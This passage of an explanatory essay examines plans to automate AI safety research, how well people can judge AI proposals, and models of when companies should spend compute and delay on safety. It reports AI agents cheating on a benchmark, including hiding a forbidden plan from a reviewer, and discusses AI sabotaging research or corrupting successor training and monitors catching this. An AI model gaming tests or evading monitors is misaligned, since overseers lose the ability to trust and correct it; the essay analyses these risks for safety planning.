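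Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, to check the agents' work. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor caught no cheating in the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners. This is encouraging, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and they say their agents were not trying very hard to evade detection.

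Honest AI researchers could also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes this from two other ways the plan could fail: sabotage and an open failure to find any solution. After an open failure, the company at least knows it has not made the next model safe and can decide not to build it. With undetected errors, the research looks convincing to people and to other AI systems, and the company goes ahead because it wrongly believes the model is safe. The paper argues that this is a serious danger because alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, and people are bad at supervising many of them.

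Judging a research proposal is one such task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

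By their estimate, other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The 77 percent applies only to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Judging by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

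The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, even though they were instructed not to. Better prompting might fix this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 percent of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

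Models seem to have a similar weakness in AI research more generally. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods to the researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers pursued. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

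On present evidence, people can check AI's safety research when there is a good test of success, but nobody has shown that they can check it reliably when there isn't. A company might therefore trust AI with a well-defined experiment and still need people to decide whether the experiment is worth running.

### Why measurable problems may come first

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), suggests giving AI "number-go-up" tasks, a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). These are problems with a numerical result that anyone can easily verify, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Developers can give them even to an AI they do not trust, because they can judge its work by the score. AI can also try hundreds of methods and learn from each score.

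People would still have to choose which metrics are worth improving and work on problems that are hard to quantify, such as whether a safety technique will still work in smarter models. frmsaul sees automation as a way to free researchers for this work, which includes developing threat models (accounts of how AI could cause harm) and new metrics.

In the same post, frmsaul notes that companies already use benchmarks to improve AI at capability research, and that some data suppliers sell tasks for this purpose. frmsaul therefore wants safety researchers to build more benchmarks, so that AI improves at safety research just as quickly. This would help with problems that people know how to measure, but if a benchmark measures a problem poorly, more AI labour will raise scores without improving safety much.

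Chen and colleagues also note that their agents could try so many methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to detect them reliably. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they were rare or harmless in weaker models. Capability research usually gets feedback more easily, so capability could improve faster than alignment even if both are automated.

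The amount of AI labour spent on safety is therefore a poor guide to whether the plan is working. A company could give safety research 10,000 AI workers, with 9,900 improving benchmark scores and 100 studying whether its safety methods will work on the next model. It could then report a large safety effort and rapid progress even though the most important problem got 1 percent of the labour. Sending more AI workers to that problem may not be enough, because people may not be able to tell whether the work is any good. The judgement of human researchers could therefore be scarce in the final stretch even when AI labour is plentiful, which is another reason to train more researchers beforehand.

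### Whether the window is long enough

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the plan works only if the window lasts at least six months or a year by default and people can see it coming. If AI went from roughly human ability to vast superintelligence in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect AI labour to safety.

A year is a long time for AI agents to work on problems where progress can be measured well. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents took hours to beat the human ideas and days to produce useful training data for a stronger model.

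Theoretical problems are different because they have to be solved in sequential steps. In the transcript published by The Cognitive Revolution, Cotra says that even 100 AI systems working in parallel might have to find three or four insights one after another. Physical defences and diplomacy face other delays. AI might work out what the United States and China could agree on, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, talk and ratify an agreement.

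Companies can also waste much of the window by acting slowly. Wiblin worried that they would debate the switch until it was too late, since they have little experience of moving enormous resources at short notice. If a company with a 12-month window took two months to recognise it and four to decide and reorganise, half the window would be gone before the extra safety research began.

Cotra herself thinks 12 months is not enough, and would like society to spread the transition over 10 or 20 years. She told 80,000 Hours that the plan is compatible with a pause, because it gives people something to do with the extra time. But she would rather advance slowly than stop for ten years and then jump suddenly. A slow advance might also produce AI that is much better at biodefence while people can still control it.

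So the premise is plausible for safety research with measurable progress, and weak for any work that needs a long series of discoveries or human agreement. A longer window would help with both, but no company can count on it.

### Whether companies will redirect the labour

Cotra told Wiblin that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that companies "just didn't actually do a big redirection". She thought it was also possible that alignment would turn out to be incredibly hard, which was the answer Wiblin had expected. None of these companies had said what fraction of its AI labour or human staff it would move to safety when the time came. OpenAI had pledged a share of its compute to safety in 2023, but the pledge covered the compute it had secured by then, not its AI labour in the final stretch.

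She told 80,000 Hours that without firmer commitments, a company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might have only 100 of them working on safety. That could be more than its whole human safety team, so the company could truthfully announce that it had greatly expanded its safety research. But it would be only 0.1 percent of the company's AI labour, with nearly all the rest available to speed up capability progress, which safety research has to keep up with.

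The figures are only an illustration, but the reasoning behind them is strong. If a leading company redirects its AI labour to safety and its rivals don't, one of them may catch up. The company will also be under the most pressure to stay ahead when the plan requires it to hold back. In the part of the interview transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution, Cotra mentioned two other tempting uses for the labour. A company could sell it to make ordinary products, or its leaders could use it to gain power for themselves.

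A law might force the switch, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to write, since someone would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. She would prefer companies to increase the share going to safety steadily as AI improves, because large organisations are bad at abrupt changes. She would also like companies to report honestly how they divide staff, inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) between safety and capability. Outsiders could then see before the final stretch whether the share was rising, while they still had time to object.

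If the companies do not redirect enough labour, outsiders could try to buy AI labour themselves. When Cotra gave the interview, more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to people's salaries, and she could imagine most of it going to AI labour within a few years. But the leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge an enormous price because it could use the same chips to train a stronger model. Cotra suggests a funder could protect itself against high prices by investing in chipmakers, or by owning chips that it rents out until it needs them. The funder would still need a company's permission to run the latest models on those chips.

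Cotra expects AI labour to be on sale at the start of the final stretch, because the leading companies are closely matched and need the revenue. Later, if each company's progress speeds up its further progress, a small lead could grow into a large one, and the leader would have less reason to sell. A funder would therefore have to buy early, and The Cognitive Revolution's transcript suggests that Open Philanthropy was not set up to do so. A typical grant began with a junior staff member and went through two to four layers of approval. Cotra did not know what process could approve a billion dollars for AI labour in time.

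## Whether effort and delay should come early or late in the stretch

A company that can do only a limited amount of safety research, or delay for only a few months, has to decide when in the final stretch to do so.

### How the cost of safety changes with capability

The safety tax is the extra resources or time needed to build a system safely rather than as fast as possible. Some people describe it as a constant share of resources that developers must spend forever, while others talk about solving alignment, after which the tax would disappear. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles these views by letting the tax vary with capability. At each level of capability C, developers need some level of safety S to avert the risk, where C and S can stand for total investment in each so far. If a problem has a permanent solution, the required S stops rising once developers find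 it. In computer security, the required S keeps rising because advances in infrastructure keep giving attackers new ways in.

Suppose a company does 100 units of research at each of four stages and always gives 25 percent of it to safety. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | New safety work needed | Total needed so far | Total done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Mild superintelligence | 35 | 40 | 50 |
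| Moderate superintelligence | 55 | 95 | 75 |
| Strong superintelligence | 5 | 100 | 100 |

By the end, the company has done exactly as much safety research as it needed, but at moderate superintelligence it was 20 units short. Moving 20 units from the last stage to the one before would have closed the gap without increasing the total. The table's figures also depend on early work keeping its value. If the 20 surplus units from the early AGI stage turned out to address the wrong problems, which is Ord's worry about nearsightedness, the company would already be short at mild superintelligence.

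The table's shape follows *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), in which Cotton-Barratt says he thinks the safety tax is low for early AGI because a system about as smart as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build its own power base. It could not easily set up a rival AI laboratory, since it would need enormous amounts of compute and would have to keep a large organisation secret. It might try to steer a leading company from inside, but the company controls the hardware and can watch for this.

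He puts the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. These systems could do enormous damage, and this is also when automated capability research is most likely to run far ahead of automated safety research. Before then, people still limit how fast any field can automate. Much later, AI can probably automate every field well, so progress depends mainly on how people divide the compute. In between, AI may be superhuman at some research and mediocre at others, and capability research has better metrics to train on.

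After that, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall, because moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the theory of alignment, developers will have had a lot of practice, and everyone will know more about which technical paths are dangerous. He also expects strong superintelligence to have the philosophical competence that good safety work may require. A commenter doubted this, giving only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test.

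Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in any of this. The low tax for early AGI seems the most doubtful part, because early AGI will help to build its successors. A system too weak to take over the world might still be able to corrupt the training of one that could. The direct danger at that stage may therefore be small even though a mistake would have serious consequences. Cotton-Barratt does not want safety work on early AGI to stop, since nobody can go back and do it later. But he wants more effort aimed at the peak, including political work so that developers can agree to accept a high tax then. AI could help them coordinate if it becomes good at this before the peak.

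He places the peak around the end of the final stretch and just after it. That is a reason to save resources for late in the stretch, and a stronger reason to save delay than to save research, because research can accumulate.

### Why a late month of delay may be worth more

While comparing ways to slow AI down, the AI Futures Project came to think that late delay is worth more. One of its own ideas was a rule limiting AI research to a constant share of a company's compute. The group noticed that most of the extra time would come at fairly low capability levels, when the group thinks it is least useful.

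A month of extra safety work late in the stretch has more risk to reduce and better AI to help, and these two advantages multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next advance in capability carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe early in the stretch and a 20 percent risk late in it. If an early month of extra work removes a twentieth of the risk, it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If a late month removes a tenth because the AI is better, it lowers the risk by 2 points, twenty times as much. The greater risk accounts for a factor of ten of this difference, and better AI for only a factor of two.

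So most of the gain in this example would remain even if the AI were no more useful late than early. It might not remain if the AI were working against its developers. The models that could help most in a late month are also the most able to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. This is one reason the AI Futures Project has considered keeping the newest models out of AI research altogether. It says a company that catches a model doing either of these things should withdraw the model until good protections are in place. During that wait, the company would have more time but less AI labour.

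In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's alignment strategy in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another. They then use better data, redesigned training and tools for reading a model's internal workings to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. They wait until then to put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

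A month late in the stretch is therefore most useful to a company that has already done the research needed to trust its AI. If the company has saved its safety research for that month, it will have to spend much of the time finding out whether its AI is honest.

### Bostrom's model of when to wait

Delay also has downsides, which Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, compares superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

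His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

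People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the fall in risk outweighs the loss to people who die in the meantime but would have survived the launch. In the basic version, this gives

best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

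Suppose launching today carries a 50 percent risk. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, by which time the risk is just over 3 percent. If safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, the best wait is 1.7 years. If it removes only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still useful.

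Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. Before AGI exists, researchers reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once they have the system to study and work with, they reduce it at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 percent for one year, then 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. This version also gives less weight to later years and assumes that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives and that life after AGI is twice as good.

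In Bostrom's model, the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it at full scale. If AGI were available today, with the slower of the two rates in the five-year phase, the pause would last 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. These pauses end when Bostrom assumes safety research slows down, so anyone who expects the rapid progress to last for three years would get a different answer. Even after the 1.3-year pause, an initial risk of 50 percent has fallen only to about 26 percent, and launching is still the best choice in the model.

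Bostrom's model also often favours reaching AGI sooner. If AGI would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to the argument Byrnes rejected, that an earlier endgame is better. Hurrying leaves fewer years for safety research, but in the model this loses little progress because Bostrom assumes that researchers advance slowly without the real system.

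Adjusting a pause in response to test results is also better than fixing its length in advance. When Bostrom adds safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail, the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, with AGI five years away, this lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 percent. The policy works only if the people in charge are willing to wait longer when a test fails.

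### Leaving out future people

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected most strongly to the person-affecting view. One argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that the calculation ignores other things living people want, such as that their children live happily and that the world doesn't end.

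Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The first critic accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

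The choice of what to maximise greatly affects how long to wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the background risk that something else destroys humanity while it waits. Suppose that this background risk is 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, that launching today carries a 20 percent risk, and that safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, people should wait about 29 years. With the same AI risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's basic formula gives about eight months. A higher background risk would shorten the 29-year wait. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

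Bostrom's paper is therefore weak evidence about how long to delay. It better supports delaying late, because that part of his argument depends on how safety research works, not on whose lives count. Someone who cares about future generations would accept a much longer pause than he does and see less reason to rush toward AGI beforehand, but would still want part of the pause to come when researchers can study the real system.

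### Spending a lead

A developer's lead is how long it could delay before its nearest rival caught up. A company six months ahead could spend up to six months on safety late in the stretch without falling behind. If it has already used four of those months on an earlier delay, it has two left.

Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or treaty, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban. If the evidence of danger is clear enough, the rival might also agree to stop. But he thinks the front-runner's lead is now only a few months, and that it is unclear who the front-runner is.

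The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. No American company could use that year to slow down alone, because another would overtake it within months. The government would have to slow them all together.

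Theft can also shrink a lead, even if the leader doesn't slow down. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and if a spy steals the best model just before a planned pause, the lead that would have allowed the pause is gone. Slowing down earlier could therefore leave the country further ahead later, if companies used the time to improve their security.

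If precautions were cheaper, a company could take more of them before losing its lead. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests that companies might get most of the safety benefit by using expensive, very safe agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which he puts at fewer than 1 percent of the total. If such an agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 1 percent of tasks would raise the total bill by only 19 percent. The company would still have to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, which may be hard when the danger comes from many ordinary-looking steps in a long research project.

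### The case against relying on a late slowdown

A month of delay may be worth more late in the stretch, but relying on late delay is risky because it may never happen. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait until AI automates coding before slowing development may change its mind when the time comes, or that people may argue about whether AI has reached that milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. The second problem is realistic, since METR's report on Anthropic came out about a year after the acceleration it measured had begun.

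Delay becomes more valuable late in the stretch, but it also means giving up more progress. If AI progress is ten times as fast then as it is now, a month's delay gives up an advance that would take ten months at today's pace. Customers and investors will want that advance, as will governments that fear a rival country. The group also expects companies to try hard to persuade risk assessors that their AI is harmless. A chief executive who readily promises a six-month pause today may find it almost impossible to begin one when the nearest competitor is three months behind.

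Early delay has problems of its own. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause could also add to the computing overhang if chips and algorithms kept improving during it. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, though that could happen with a late pause too.

Some members of the AI Futures Project think an aggressive slowdown would clearly be good now, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. Both groups are confident that one should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, and both support trying a moderate version immediately, such as a small minimum share of compute for safety, so that governments and companies learn how to do it. Such a trial would use up little of the lead. It would also give auditors time to learn how a company's systems work and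 let rivals find out whether they can trust one another's figures. Both would be hard to do for the first time in the middle of an 18-month stretch.

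## A model of dividing compute among capability, safety and customers

If a company gives safety research more compute, capability research or customers must get less. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this choice and asks where the extra compute should come from and whether the company should use it early or late in the final stretch.

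In the model, one regulator decides how one company divides its compute, and the company obeys. The regulator aims to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, within two limits. Customers can lose only a set amount of service, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company. Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the results depend on that example being right and are not forecasts.

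### Capability, knowledge and hazard

The company divides its compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers. For full speed, Gan sets them at 50, 5 and 45 percent. The company's total compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months the same 5 percent is eight times as much compute.

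Capability starts at 0, the Automated Coder, and ends at 1, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In between, it grows each month by

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the current capability and K is the company's total compute, so x × K is the compute for capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research when AI with capability F helps the researchers, and it rises tenfold over the stretch. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so four times the compute doubles the pace.

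Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end. At full speed, the company needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 3 months to cover the second.

Suppose the company halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent. At any given capability and date, it now works at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its former pace. With a fixed stock of chips, the 18 months would become 25.5. But the stock grows, and compute that doubles every six months doubles research capacity, (x × K)^ε, every 12. The finishing month T therefore satisfies

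2^(T/12) − 1 = √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

which gives T = 22.1, a delay of only 4.1 months. The slower company gets to the later levels when it has more chips.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds

learning = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

where σ is what a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent raises the bracket from 1 to 1.21, so researchers learn about a fifth faster. Even if the company gave all its compute to safety, they would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

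The last equation gives the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the risk per month of having AI of capability F in use. The longer people use it, the more chances it has to escape their control. The second, k(F), is the risk per step of capability, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion. In the baseline, a month of research at the usual share cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, and a year cuts it by 64 percent.

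A company that slows down takes the same steps but spends more months at each level, so it adds to the risk that builds up each month and leaves the risk from each step unchanged. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, works out the extreme case in which researchers learn nothing from safety research. In that case, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

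Adding up the hazard over the whole stretch gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed the risk is 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan assumes that half of it comes from each kind of risk and that three-quarters falls in the second half of the capability range, which is the last three months. A month at the final hazard rate would carry a 70 percent risk.

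### Who should give up the compute

Gan compares the two sources of compute by what customers lose. The value of the service at any moment is proportional to the square root of the product of model quality and customer compute, so each further chip taken from customers reduces this value by more than the last. In the main version, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the service they would get during a full-speed stretch, or about 2.1 months of average service.

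If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, this budget allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent. Customers get 35.2 percent of compute, capability research still gets 50 percent, and every level of capability arrives on its original date.

If the compute comes from capability research instead, each percentage point delays the end of the stretch by about three days. The delay lowers hazard by giving researchers longer to learn before each new level, but raises it by keeping the company at each level longer. In the baseline, the first effect is more than five times as large as the second, so taking a point of compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers. The advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

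Customers lose from the delay too. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs when the stretch ends. The second loss depends on whether customers can use those chips. If they can use all of them, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent at the end, so every month of delay is a large loss. If they can use none, for example because the company built its data centres for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose only earlier access to better models.

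| Customer share after the stretch | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, compute from customers | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45 percent | 0.084 | 0.111 |

When the customer share is above the break-even point of 63.5 percent, the compute for safety should come from customers alone, and below that point some should also come from capability research. This rule is hard to apply at the start of the stretch because it depends on how many chips customers will be able to use after AI has surpassed the best experts, which nobody knows.

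In some conditions, though, the choice between taking compute from capability research and taking it from customers doesn't depend on what customers can use later. If capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, it should give some up, because each point taken from a large share causes less delay. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that the company may be above that threshold. If capability research has less than 42 percent, customers should give up the compute instead. Research should also give up the compute if its pace responds to compute much less than the square root implies, and customers should if it responds much more.

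The threshold also depends on how much safety researchers can learn without dedicated compute. It rises to 75 percent if three-quarters of their learning needs none, and to 116 percent if nine-tenths needs none. Customers can never have more than 100 percent of compute, so in the second case it is always better to slow capability research. Extra months would help the safety researchers much more than extra chips.

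The least secure assumption is that the value of customer service grows with the square root of compute and quality. If it grows with the fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent. If it grows with the power ¾, the threshold falls to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers even if they can never use more than 45 percent. Gan describes the square root as a choice rather than an estimate, and the available evidence is against it. The square root implies that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 2 percent, but short-run estimates for language models put the rise at just over 1 percent. That implies a demand curve so steep that compute should always come from capability research. Customers may respond more over several years, but current evidence makes the case for taking the compute from capability research look stronger than the baseline suggests.

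Other changes have little effect on the threshold. It stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether the stretch lasts 9, 18 or 36 months, and between 61.8 and 65.3 percent under different assumptions about when the danger arises, which kind of risk causes it and how much a pause would help. The probability of catastrophe at full speed does not affect the threshold, because lowering that probability reduces the benefit of both sources in the same proportion.

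### When to spend it

Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of compute, taken from customers' share, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of the same safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the constant share lowers it to 16.3 percent and early use lowers it to 13.8 percent.

A company could get most of the gain from good timing by changing safety's share of compute only once. It could give safety 25.8 percent until capability reaches 0.3 and then go back to 5 percent, which would leave a risk of 52.1 percent. The best schedule Gan found has twelve steps. It starts with more than a third of compute on safety and lowers the share at every step until it is back at 5 percent halfway through the capability range.

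The enlarged safety programme lasts somewhat longer than "early" suggests. Because capability grows slowly at first, the single change of plan comes at about month 12 of 18, and the twelve-step schedule returns to 5 percent at about month 15. The company therefore runs the enlarged programme for most of the stretch and ends it just before the most dangerous three months.

One reason to put compute into safety research early is that a method researchers discover in the second month lowers the hazard in every later month, including the last three. Discoveries in the final week come too late to reduce the total hazard much.

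Early spending also costs customers less. A tenth of the company's compute is a small number of chips at the start, and they run a weaker model. By the end, a tenth is eight times as much compute, and each unit of it gives customers a much better service. For a schedule that divides compute between safety and customers as well as possible, Gan derives

monthly change in ln(s ÷ i) = −2 × hazard ÷ A − G + 2r − μ × pace

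A is the hazard still to come, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the monthly discount rate, and μ is the rate at which service quality improves with capability. Only discounting pushes safety spending later, and at 3 percent a year its effect is small. Compute growth and discounting alone make the ratio of safety to customer compute fall by about 10.5 percent a month, and the hazard and service quality terms make it fall faster.

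The equation has a compute-growth term because Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. In the model, researchers learn as much from ten percent of compute in the first month as in the eighteenth, although it is far fewer chips in the first month. This is hard to believe for experiments that need large models. If the part of safety research that uses compute benefits from the growing stock of chips, with the same square-root returns, G drops out of the equation. Early spending would still be favoured, though less strongly.

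Economists' models of growth and existential risk often reach the opposite conclusion. In those models, a society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer, because further consumption matters less to it. Gan's budget lacks this effect because a unit of service is worth the same at every date, apart from the small discount.

At the 11.5 percent budget, timing matters far more than where the compute comes from. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well as customer service lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. The source of the compute matters much more at larger budgets, as the results for the twelve-step schedules show.

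| Service customers can lose | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if capability research can too, and customers can use 95 percent later | Risk if capability research can too, and customers can use only 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 51.0 percent | 51.0 percent | 50.1 percent |
| 34.5 percent | 36.0 percent | 33.9 percent | 28.2 percent |
| 69.1 percent | 30.0 percent | 21.1 percent | 14.5 percent |

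The best time to cut capability research is also at the start. Early cuts delay every later capability level, so researchers have more time before each one, and the company spends the extra months with AI that is still fairly safe.

One version of the model appeared to reduce the risk much further, to 38.6 percent on the smallest budget, by nearly stopping capability research in the second half of the capability range. Gan traced the gain to an inconsistency. In that version, customers went back to 45 percent of compute once the stretch was over, even though they could have used more, so a company that was slow to finish could serve them better than one that had finished. With consistent assumptions about what happens after the stretch, the gain vanished.

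### Why this differs from the case for late delay

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most late in the final stretch. This seems compatible with Gan's schedule, which causes no delay when the compute for safety research comes from the customers' share. A company could do extra safety research early and still save its delay for the end.

But the same model also favours early delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan values a short pause in capability research by

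hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

where m is the knowledge researchers gain in a month, A is again the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use while everybody waits. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the stretch goes on and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is so dangerous that another month with it costs more than the research saves.

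The invented example used earlier to explain the value of late delay gave the opposite answer because in it an early month of work reduced only the early risk. In Gan's model, that work also reduces the late risk, which makes up most of the danger. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety findings from weaker AI systems still hold for stronger ones, and how much safety research improves when stronger AI can help with it.

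Gan tests both points with a 12-month pause during which the company moves its capability compute to safety research. In the baseline, the best time to start the pause is the very beginning, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This is still the best time if safety research becomes three times as productive over the stretch. If instead half the protection from early knowledge is lost by the end, the best start moves to month 2.1, but this is barely better than pausing at once. Waiting clearly helps only if both happen. The best start is then month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

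So early pauses do well under quite different assumptions, but the range tested may be too narrow. In the baseline, AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the stretch but doesn't make safety research any more productive. The experiments by Chen and colleagues make the assumption about safety research hard to accept for problems with a clear measure of success. Gan calculates that, if early knowledge keeps its value, safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive before a company should spend relatively more on it later. A tenfold rise, matching capability research, would exceed that minimum but might still not justify spending relatively more later, because the remaining hazard keeps shrinking.

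The formula for a pause also assumes that the company keeps using its current model. If it could withdraw a dangerous model during a late pause, w would be close to zero and the pause would no longer add risk. An early pause would still save more, since more hazard would lie ahead.

Growing compute gives early pauses a further advantage. According to Gan, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything from it, because the company would come back with more chips and spend less time at each dangerous level. This advantage is questionable because it assumes that a step in capability is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. People who worry about a computing overhang fear exactly that rapid catch-up.

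The strongest objection to the model is that it ends too soon. The baseline leaves out any danger after AI surpasses the top experts, whereas Cotton-Barratt expects the need for safety work to be greatest around the end of the final stretch and just after it. Gan finds that late delay becomes worthwhile if danger continues, because knowledge gained at the end then protects people afterwards. This is a reason to save some delay for late in the stretch, but a weaker reason to postpone safety research, since early findings would also help afterwards if they held up.

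### What the numbers rest on

The AI Futures Project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. The figures include the 18-month stretch, the 75 percent risk and an estimate that good regulation could lower that risk to around 40 percent.

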